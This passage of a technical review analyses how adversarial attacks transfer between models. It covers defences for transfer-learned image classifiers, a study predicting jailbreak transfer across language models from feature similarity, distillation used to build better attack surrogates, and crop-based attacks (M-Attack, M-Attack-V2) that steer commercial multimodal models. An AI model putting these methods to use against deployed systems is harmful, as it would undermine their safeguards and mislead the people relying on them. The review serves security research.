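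A large distance D between the two models doesn't by itself guarantee protection. Suppose training added the same list of numbers, c, to the features of every image, so that S_K(x) = T_K(x) + c. A large enough c would satisfy the requirement. But c cancels when the attacker compares two images, so an altered photograph of Anna would be exactly as close to the photograph of Boris in the student as in the teacher. The fall in success rates shows that training did more than add the same c to every image's features.

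A drop in targeted success also doesn't prove that the features have changed. Wang and colleagues tested another defence that left the face student unchanged and deleted random pixels from each image before classifying it. Deleting about 40 percent of the pixels cut targeted success to 30.3 percent, almost the same as with the retrained student, but accuracy fell further, to 91.4 percent. Feature matching seems to depend on precise pixel changes that many kinds of interference can disrupt. Retraining every layer may also have made the student less sensitive to small changes in general. Attacking the retrained student directly would help to show how much its distance from the teacher protected it.

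Wang and colleagues see no clear way around the retraining defence, because an attacker can't copy the new student without its training data. But an attacker may not need a copy, since the generator attack often reached the target even on students whose encoder shared no weights with the attacker's. The defence also lengthens training, from several minutes to about two hours for the face student.

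### Five tasks and several ways to use a teacher

In *Renofeation*, Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020) separated starting a student from its teacher's weights from training its features to resemble the teacher's. They trained students with each, both or neither on five tasks: recognizing dog breeds, bird species, human actions, indoor scenes and kinds of flower. The teacher was a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet.

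Their attack was untargeted. Like Rezaei and Liu's, it drove one of the teacher's final features to an extreme value, but it started from an ordinary photograph and could change each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than six times the usual limit of 16/255. The table shows their results averaged over the five tasks, counting only errors on images that the student had classified correctly before the attack.

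| Starting weights | Pulled toward the teacher's features | Accuracy | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's, all but the last layer frozen | (identical) | 77.2% | 92.1% |
| Teacher's, all layers retrained | Yes | 83.0% | 74.3% |
| Teacher's, all layers retrained | No | 81.6% | 56.5% |
| Random | Yes | 81.7% | 31.8% |
| Random | No | 67.9% | 5.5% |

Since every row covers the same five tasks, the tasks can't explain the differences between rows. Starting from the teacher's weights raised the error rate by 43 points when training also pulled the features together, and by 51 points when it didn't. Pulling the features together added between 18 and 26 points. The students that took nothing from the teacher were hardly affected, so the attack depended on how closely a student resembled the teacher and not just on the size of the changes. Training length also varied, with 30,000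 steps for students that started from the teacher's weights and 90,000 for those that started from random weights.

In the fourth row, the student started from random weights and learned to imitate the teacher's features, yet it was much safer than a student that started from the teacher's weights. Chin and colleagues point out that training can enforce this similarity only on the few training images. The two models may agree on ordinary photographs but respond differently to altered ones.

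The defence, Renofeation, adds two techniques to the setup in this fourth row to stop the student from imitating the teacher too closely. Dropout hides a random 10 percent of the features during training, and weight averaging combines the student's weights from many points late in training. The error rate fell to 6.9 percent on average, and accuracy stayed at 81.7 percent. Adversarial training of the students in the second row lowered their error rate only from 74.3 to 54.7 percent. Renofeation's main loss of accuracy was on dogs, where it reached 78.1 percent, compared with 84.4 percent for the second row's student. Every image in the dog dataset comes from ImageNet, so this student had the most accuracy to lose by giving up the teacher's weights.

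When students kept the teacher frozen, error rates were high on every task, from 86 percent on flowers to 96 percent on birds and dogs. The task mattered much more when students retrained every layer from the teacher's weights, which allowed the features to change. Error rates then ranged from 14 percent on flowers to 89 percent on dogs. Learning dog breeds from an ImageNet teacher probably requires little change to the features, which would explain why the dog student stayed so vulnerable.

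Chin and colleagues found that students farther from the teacher, in weights or in features, had lower error rates. The pattern was quite regular within a single task. For dogs, the average feature distance rose from 0.70 to 1.00 as they added the two techniques to the fourth row's student, and the error rate fell from 37.9 to 9.8 percent. The pattern did not hold between tasks. Before the additions, the flower student had a smaller feature distance than the action student (0.56 compared with 0.72) but also a much lower error rate (14.3 compared with 60.8 percent). Raw feature distance can help to compare two students with the same task, but it seems a poor guide to which of two tasks is riskier.

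### Adding encoders that the attacker did not use

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, leave the student partly similar to the attacker's model and surround that part with dissimilar ones. Their defence, ZePAD, combines three encoders. Two are public encoders with different training methods, both hardened by adversarial training, and the developer trains the third on their own images. Each encoder has its own output layers, and more confident encoders get more say in the final answer. If m is an encoder's highest class probability, its weight is proportional to

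m · e^(3(m − 0.5)).

An encoder that is 90 percent sure counts about six times as much as one that is 50 percent sure.

The tests used only untargeted attacks. In one, the student classified Animals-10 images with an encoder that the attacker knew, and the attack cut its accuracy to 35.5 percent. The full defence raised accuracy under attack to 74.7 percent. The extra encoders without adversarial training raised it to 59.4 percent, which is more than half of that gain. They reduced the influence of the encoder that the attacker knew, but did not make it less similar to the attacker's copy.

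A targeted attack might have a different result. If an altered image closely matches a target image, the known encoder could be very confident in the target class while the other two are unsure, and the weighting would then favour the known encoder. The other two might instead stay confident in the original class. A targeted test would be needed to find out which happens.

### Features that differ only by a rotation

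Two models can have very different features and still be equally vulnerable to the same altered images, as Gupta and colleagues' pair of networks were. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows which kind of similarity matters instead, using small networks simple enough to analyse exactly.

Each input to these networks consists of groups of numbers, one group per class, and the correct class is the group with the largest total. In the case they illustrate, a network has to represent seven classes with only two features. Seven directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions, so evidence for one class also changes the scores of others. Let W be the matrix that turns inputs into features, and let w_j and w_k be the output weights of classes j and k. The most efficient way to raise class k above class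 j is to change the input in the direction

Wᵀ(w_k − w_j).

Rotating all the features and output weights together doesn't change this direction, so the best attack stays the same. The attack depends on how the classes are positioned relative to one another, not on the individual features.

Stevinson and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then tested whether attacks made on one network worked on another. When all the inputs varied independently, each network arranged its classes differently, and 5 percent of attacks transferred. When the classes tended to appear in pairs, the arrangements became more alike, and 33 percent transferred. When neighbouring classes in a fixed circular order tended to appear together, the networks all learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98 percent transferred.

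The labels and the rule for the correct answer stayed the same, so neither can explain the increase. However, the researchers made the features more similar by changing the training data, and that change may have had other effects. They also counted any change to a wrong class as a success. The formula, though, describes a push toward one chosen class, which suggests targeted attacks should also transfer between networks with the same arrangement.

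Gupta and colleagues tested a targeted attack on ten ResNet18 classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. They made one perturbation that pushed 20 CIFAR-10 images of one class toward another chosen class. It worked on the other classifiers about as often as on those used to make it, or slightly less often. They also added a perturbation directly to a classifier's inner features, but this mostly failed on the others. The classifiers were therefore similar enough for a targeted attack on images to transfer, even though their individual features did not match.

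The attack was strong, with a smallest budget of 0.25, about four times the usual 16/255 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. Still, the result means an attack can reach a chosen class without the close match in features that a frozen layer provides. It also means the feature distances in the two defences may overstate how different a student is from its teacher, and a measure that ignores rotations would be better.

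### Counting shared neighbours

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) uses a measure with this property. The researchers give both models the same large set of inputs and find, for each input, which other inputs have the closest features in each model. They then measure how often these closest inputs are the same in both models.

Suppose the inputs are questions, and each model lists the two nearest neighbours of "How do I bake bread?" The first model lists a question about pizza dough and one about boiling eggs. The second lists the same question about pizza dough and one about buying flour. Together they name three different neighbours and agree on one, which gives a similarity of 1/3. The full measure pools these counts over all the inputs:

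similarity = neighbour links found in both models / neighbour links found in at least one.

The score is 1 if every input has the same neighbours in both models and 0 if no neighbours are shared. Rotating one model's features, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change which inputs are closest, so it doesn't affect the score. The score can also compare models with different numbers of features.

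Angell and colleagues compared the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless instructions. They used features from a layer four-fifths of the way through each model, because similarity there predicted transfer best. A score of 0.5 means that two models share about 67 of an instruction's 100 neighbours on average. Two models with unrelated features would share about one, for a score of roughly 0.005.

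### Twenty language models

Angell and colleagues compared 20 language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They tested attacks meant to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The 20 models form 190 pairs, or 380 if each direction of attack is counted separately.

For each pair of models, they used AUC, as in the medical experiments, to measure how well an attack's strength on one model predicted whether it would work on the other. Here, AUC is the probability that a random attack that worked on the second model had been stronger on the first than a random attack that failed on the second. They averaged the AUCs from the two directions.

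This score rose with similarity. None of the very similar pairs had a low score, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. High similarity therefore seems almost sufficient for an attack's strength on one model to carry over to another, though it isn't necessary. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but that group contains only six models, which form 15 pairs, and three of the models are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

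The comparison shows that similar models tend to be vulnerable to the same attacks, but the score doesn't measure how often an attack transfers. If only 5 of 1,000 attacks worked on the second model, and those were the five strongest on the first, the prediction would be perfect even though almost every attack had failed.

It also has the same weakness as comparisons of student tasks, which is that the researchers did not choose how similar the models would be. Of the 190 pairs, 57 come from a single family, whose members often share training data, design and training methods. Any of these could make two models both similar internally and vulnerable to the same attacks. Tasks varied little, though, since all 20 models are general assistants that answer in text.

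Attacks often transfer better from one model to another than in the reverse direction, even though the similarity between the two models is the same both ways. Averaging the two directions hides this difference. Awad and colleagues traced the predictions of adversarially trained image models back to parts of the image to explain why these models make better surrogates. They concluded that the models rely more on general features of objects, which many other models also use. A surrogate's training can therefore affect transfer in ways that a single similarity score for the pair doesn't measure.

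Fine-tuning usually leaves a model close to its starting point. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks made on a pretrained language model transferred better to its fine-tuned versions than attacks made on unrelated pretrained models did.

### Raising similarity by distillation

Angell and colleagues then changed the similarity. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model (the student) to copy the other model's (the teacher's) answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The student was the attacker's model and the teacher was the victim, as in *Model Mimic Attack*.

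| Teacher (victim) | Student (attacker's model) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion |

Similarity increased in all three pairs. For the Gemma teacher it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. In the other two pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came well before the student had seen all the data once.

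Attacks that were strong on the student also became more successful against the teacher. This was true in all three pairs, both for a fixed set of attacks and for new ones made on the student after distillation. The teacher did not change, and the student was never trained on the teacher's responses to harmful requests. Copying the teacher's harmless behaviour was enough to make the student a better stand-in for developing attacks.

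### Other effects of distillation

Angell and colleagues conclude that the added similarity caused the improvement. Distillation made attacks transfer better, but it changed more than the student's features, so similarity may not be the whole reason.

One possibility is that the mixture of training data changed which attacks the student resisted. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's tendency to refuse, so the researchers added 5,120 refusals that the student had written before distillation. They measured transfer only for attacks that were strong on the student, and this set changed during training. Suppose 100 attacks are strong on the student at first and 50 of them work on the teacher. If distillation makes the student resist 40 of the attacks that don't work on the teacher, the transfer rate rises from 50 to 83 percent, even though no attack has improved.

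New attacks made on the distilled student also transferred better, which is harder to explain by this kind of selection. But all three teachers were larger than their students, and distillation from a larger model may have made the students more capable in general. Attacks made on a more capable student might transfer better to any model, including models it wasn't distilled from.

Another reason for caution is that transfer did not rise in step with similarity during training. Angell and colleagues think this is because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas an attack's success depends on the whole model. That is plausible, but the mismatch could also arise if part of the improvement in transfer had a different cause, such as the student's wording becoming more like the teacher's.

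Further tests would help separate these explanations. Researchers could try the distilled student's attacks on a third model that is neither its teacher nor closely related to it. If success rose just as much there, similarity to the teacher could not be the main cause. They could also train a second copy of the student on the same instructions with answers from a different model, which would keep the amount and kind of training the same. Distillation within a model family could be another check. It barely changed similarity when Angell and colleagues tried it with two Llama models, so a large rise in transfer there would count against their explanation.

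### From forbidden answers to chosen classes

Getting a model to give a forbidden answer resembles a targeted attack because the model has to produce a particular kind of output, not just any error. But the target is broader. Many different answers can count as a success, whereas an attack on the face student succeeds only if the student answers "Boris."

Language models also have no fixed list of classes. Any of the 20 models could in principle give the forbidden answer, so none of them lacks the target. The results suggest that internal similarity helps attacks transfer when both models can produce the target output, but they can't show whether greater similarity makes up for missing labels. The face student, which shares no labels with its teacher, provides better evidence on that question. Targeted attacks on it worked well when its features were identical to the teacher's and much less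 well after Wang and colleagues made them less similar.

That defence is the only one of the three that was tested against targeted attacks. Its results suggest that untargeted tests may underestimate how much a targeted attacker depends on similar features, since the defence lowered the error rate on the face student by less than 9 points but the targeted success rate by almost 62 points. Renofeation's error rate of about 7 percent is also an upper limit on targeted success, but only for the attack that Chin and colleagues used. An attack that matches a target image could cause more errors.

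The most useful next experiment would combine the two designs by running the feature-matching attack on students trained in each of the ways that Chin and colleagues compared, with the same tasks and budget. Researchers could also measure each student's similarity to the teacher by shared neighbours, on both altered and ordinary images. This would show how the success of targeted attacks changes with internal similarity when the labels, images and teacher stay the same.

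## Tests on deployed services and commercial models

In almost all the experiments so far, the researchers chose the victim's labels and training data. An attacker facing a commercial model can't choose these, and usually doesn't know what the company trained it on.

### Students built from tutorials

For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues built student models by following transfer-learning tutorials for Google Cloud ML, Microsoft's Cognitive Toolkit (CNTK) and PyTorch, which Facebook first developed. The tutorials supplied the datasets, which determined the students' labels and images. The researchers then ran their feature-matching attack on each student.

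| Tutorial | Student's task | Teacher | DSSIM budget | Targeted success rate | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud ML | 5 kinds of flower | InceptionV3 | 0.001 | 96.5% | 20% |
| CNTK | 102 kinds of flower | VGG16 | 0.003 | 99.4% | 1% |
| PyTorch | Ants and bees | ResNet18 | 0.001 | 88.0% | 50% |

In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues summarise the results as a success rate above 88 percent for targeted attacks on all three services. However, they built all three student models themselves, the Google one on their own computer, and attacked no deployed system. They chose not to attack models belonging to Google's customers, for ethical reasons, and shared their findings with Google, Microsoft and Facebook before publication.

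All three student models had every layer frozen except the last, but only Google's tutorial did this by default. PyTorch's tutorial offered both freezing and full retraining, and indicated that freezing gave higher accuracy. The tutorial for Microsoft's CNTK retrained every layer of a ResNet18 teacher by default. The researchers used a frozen VGG16 instead, so the highest rate in the table doesn't apply to someone who followed that tutorial as written.

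The PyTorch student had only two classes, so its result is the weakest evidence of the attacker's control. It was also the student that stayed easy to attack after brief retraining of every layer, with an attack success rate of 87.4 percent.

The attacker also doesn't need to know beforehand which teacher a student came from, since Wang and colleagues could often identify the teacher by sending the student a few specially made images.

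### Four commercial image-recognition services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked four commercial services: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They trained surrogates on ten ImageNet classes, altered 200 photographs with nine attacks, and sent the altered images to each service.

The success of an attack was hard to judge because each service has its own list of labels, much longer than the attacker's, and returns several labels for one image. For a photo of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" with 91.7 percent confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7 percent and "Baseball" with 78.9 percent. If an attacker wants another image to be labelled a baseball and the service returns "Sports", it's unclear whether the attack has worked.

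Mao and colleagues dealt with this in three steps:

1. They sent unaltered images of each class to each service and picked out, by hand, the returned labels that fitted the class.
2. They ignored any label below a confidence threshold, which was 50 percent for Google and AWS and 10 percent for Aliyun and Baidu.
3. They counted an altered image as a match if any remaining label fitted the class that the surrogate had assigned to it.

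Including "Sports" in the list of accepted labels for baseball raises the matching rate, and leaving out suitable labels lowers it. The matching rate also differs from an ordinary targeted success rate, because the target was whatever class the surrogate gave the altered image. Most of the nine attacks were untargeted, meaning the attacker had not chosen that class in advance.

The table gives averages over all attacks made with ResNet surrogates. An image counts as an error if none of the service's labels fit its original class.

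| Service | Matching rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 10.0% | 23.2% |
| Aliyun | 9.7% | 6.4% |
| AWS | 3.8% | 7.1% |
| Baidu | 2.9% | 19.3% |

Aliyun's matching rate is higher than its error rate, which is possible because a service can return the target label and a correct label together. Aliyun must have returned a correct label for at least a third of the matching images, so the attack failed to hide the original object in those images.

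Mao and colleagues point out that all four matching rates are significantly above zero, contrary to earlier claims that targeted attacks almost never transfer. But zero is too low a baseline when a service returns several labels and some of the accepted ones are very broad. Mao and colleagues advise against ranking the services by these rates, since the label lists and thresholds differed.

A second task, classifying a face as male or female, avoided the label problem because the surrogates had the same two classes as the three services that could do it. On average, the attacks made the services classify women as men 2.8 to 8.2 percent of the time and men as women 3.6 to 11.7 percent of the time. Sharing labels with the victim was clearly not enough for these attacks to work well. The attacks were also fairly weak by later standards, and the choice of attack and the choice of service were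 the two factors that mattered most.

In the object task, surrogates pretrained on ImageNet had matching rates 2.0 percentage points higher than surrogates trained from scratch, but error rates 1.8 points lower. If pretraining had simply made the surrogates more like the services, both rates should have risen, as they did in the face task. Mao and colleagues conclude that similarity between models is extremely difficult to define. Another reading is that targeted success depends more on similar features than errors do. The defence of the face student is consistent with this, since it reduced targeted success far more than it reduced errors.

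### The first high success rates on multimodal models

Multimodal models such as GPT-4o accept images and answer in free text, without a fixed list of labels. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a photograph as the target, as the attacks on unseen datasets did. Its method, M-Attack, needs only public CLIP models as surrogates. At each of 300 steps, it takes a random crop of the image being altered, enlarges it to full size, and adjusts the pixels to bring the crop's features closer to those of the target image or a crop of it. The budget was the usual 16/255.

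As in the tests on satellite images, a language model rated how similar the victim's descriptions of the altered and target images were, but here a score above 0.3 counted as a success. Using a language model avoids matching two lists of labels by hand, but the threshold is arbitrary and fairly lenient. For a second measure, people wrote several keywords for each target image, such as "kid, eating, cake", and GPT-4o checked how many the victim's description matched.

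| Victim | Judged a success | At least a quarter of keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 3% |

An older attack, AttackVLM, provides a rough baseline. With the same budget, it succeeded 0 to 2 percent of the time on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, so unrelated descriptions rarely passed the similarity test. Between 4 and 9 percent of its images still matched at least a quarter of the keywords. Both rates were far higher for M-Attack on every model in the table. The last column shows that the attacker's control was limited, since the victim model usually described something like the target but seldom all of it.

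Li and colleagues also found that comparing whole images instead of crops brought the altered image's features closest to the target's in the surrogates, but made the attack least successful on the commercial models. This is consistent with the theorem about matching features, which guarantees success only when the victim shares the attacker's layers. When the models are separate, an attack can bring the features closer by exploiting details that affect only the surrogates. Random crops seem to make this harder.

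### Newer models

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) improved the method and tested it on much newer models in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. Their version, M-Attack-V2, averages the adjustments from ten crops at each step and adds a few pictures similar to the target, so the result depends less on any one crop or picture. It uses four versions of CLIP as surrogates. In a further test, the researchers added InternVL3-1B, a small multimodal model, and DINOv2, an image model trained without labels.

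| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2 with two more surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 99% |

With four surrogates, M-Attack-V2 matched every keyword for 20 percent of images on GPT-6 Astra, 16 percent on GPT-6.1 Sol and 48 percent on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

In 2025, the original M-Attack succeeded more often on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's, but the order has since reversed. Its success rate fell from 95 percent on GPT-4o to 40 percent on GPT-6 Astra, while on Claude's Sonnet models it rose from 29 to 85 percent. The language model that judged the descriptions also changed, but that is unlikely to explain such large changes in opposite directions.

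Smaller differences between the rates are unreliable. Each rate comes from 100 pairs of images, so a rate of 60 percent has a margin of error of about ten points. The same paper also reports a rate of 68 percent for GPT-6 Astra, instead of 60, in a test of the attack's components.

A larger test used 1,000 pairs per model and the stricter threshold of 0.5. There, the attack proposed in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* succeeded 67 to 82 percent of the time on six commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the researchers repeated the test in August 2026 on Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6, the average success rate was 66.7 percent. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026)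 reports that another attack succeeded 69.2 percent of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5 percent on Claude 4.7, so a newer version isn't necessarily safer.

Reasoning before answering doesn't seem to protect a model much from these attacks. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 98 percent of the time on o3, which can reason about images. The model's answers sometimes mentioned suspicious marks in the picture but still described the target. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning and ordinary versions of a model have similar vision components, so both start from the same misleading features.

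Success rates from different papers are not comparable, even for the same attack. AnyAttack, published before M-Attack, succeeded between 19 and 31 percent of the time in Zhao and colleagues' tests on the three newest models. In the test with 1,000 pairs, it never exceeded 1 percent on any of the six commercial models, although those models were older. That test's stricter threshold can't explain the whole difference, because the average similarity score was only about 0.03, so few descriptions could have passed even the lenient threshold. The images, judge and surrogates also differed.

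Whether an attack appears to work at all can still depend on the threshold. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also scored attacks at a threshold of 0.9. At that threshold, AnyAttack and three other older methods had a success rate of zero on all six commercial models tested.

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the researchers altered an AI-generated picture of a woman to match the features of a picture of a man. When shown the original and altered pictures side by side, Claude Opus 4.6 said they showed different people and cited their apparent genders. Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking also said the people were different. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), the ordinary browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude all described elephants and their surroundings when shown an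 altered picture of a pizza. These were selected examples, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed.

### Why success can't be credited to one kind of similarity

The companies don't disclose their models' training images or the design of the parts that process images. A high success rate could mean that a commercial model contains an image encoder related to CLIP, or that the model and CLIP learned from many of the same web photographs. It could also mean that models trained on quite different photographs still learn similar features for common objects. The tests can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether any commercial model is a student of a surrogate, meaning that its training started from the surrogate's weights.

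The reversal between GPT and Claude is equally hard to interpret, because either company could have changed its image encoder, its training data or the way it resizes images, or added a defence. Zhao and colleagues added two more surrogates at once, so the resulting gain doesn't resolve this. GPT-6 Astra might resemble one of them, or a more varied set of surrogates might produce perturbations that work on more models.

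Models with public weights allow a partial check, because their relationship to the surrogates is better known. The test with 1,000 pairs included InternVL3-78B, a much larger relative of the surrogate InternVL3-1B, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which belongs to a different family from all five surrogates. If family resemblance determined whether attacks transfer, they should have worked better on InternVL3-78B than on Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

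| Attack, with the same five surrogates | InternVL3-78B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 44.0% | 57.1% |
| FOA | 49.0% | 61.7% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 64.8% | 69.3% |
| MPCAttack | 77.2% | 71.4% |
| IAU-FOA | 87.1% | 82.3% |

Only the two strongest attacks did better on the victim related to the surrogate. The two victims differ in more than their family, so one may be harder to attack for other reasons. But which victim was easier to steer also changed with the attack, so even a known relationship between surrogate and victim didn't predict it.
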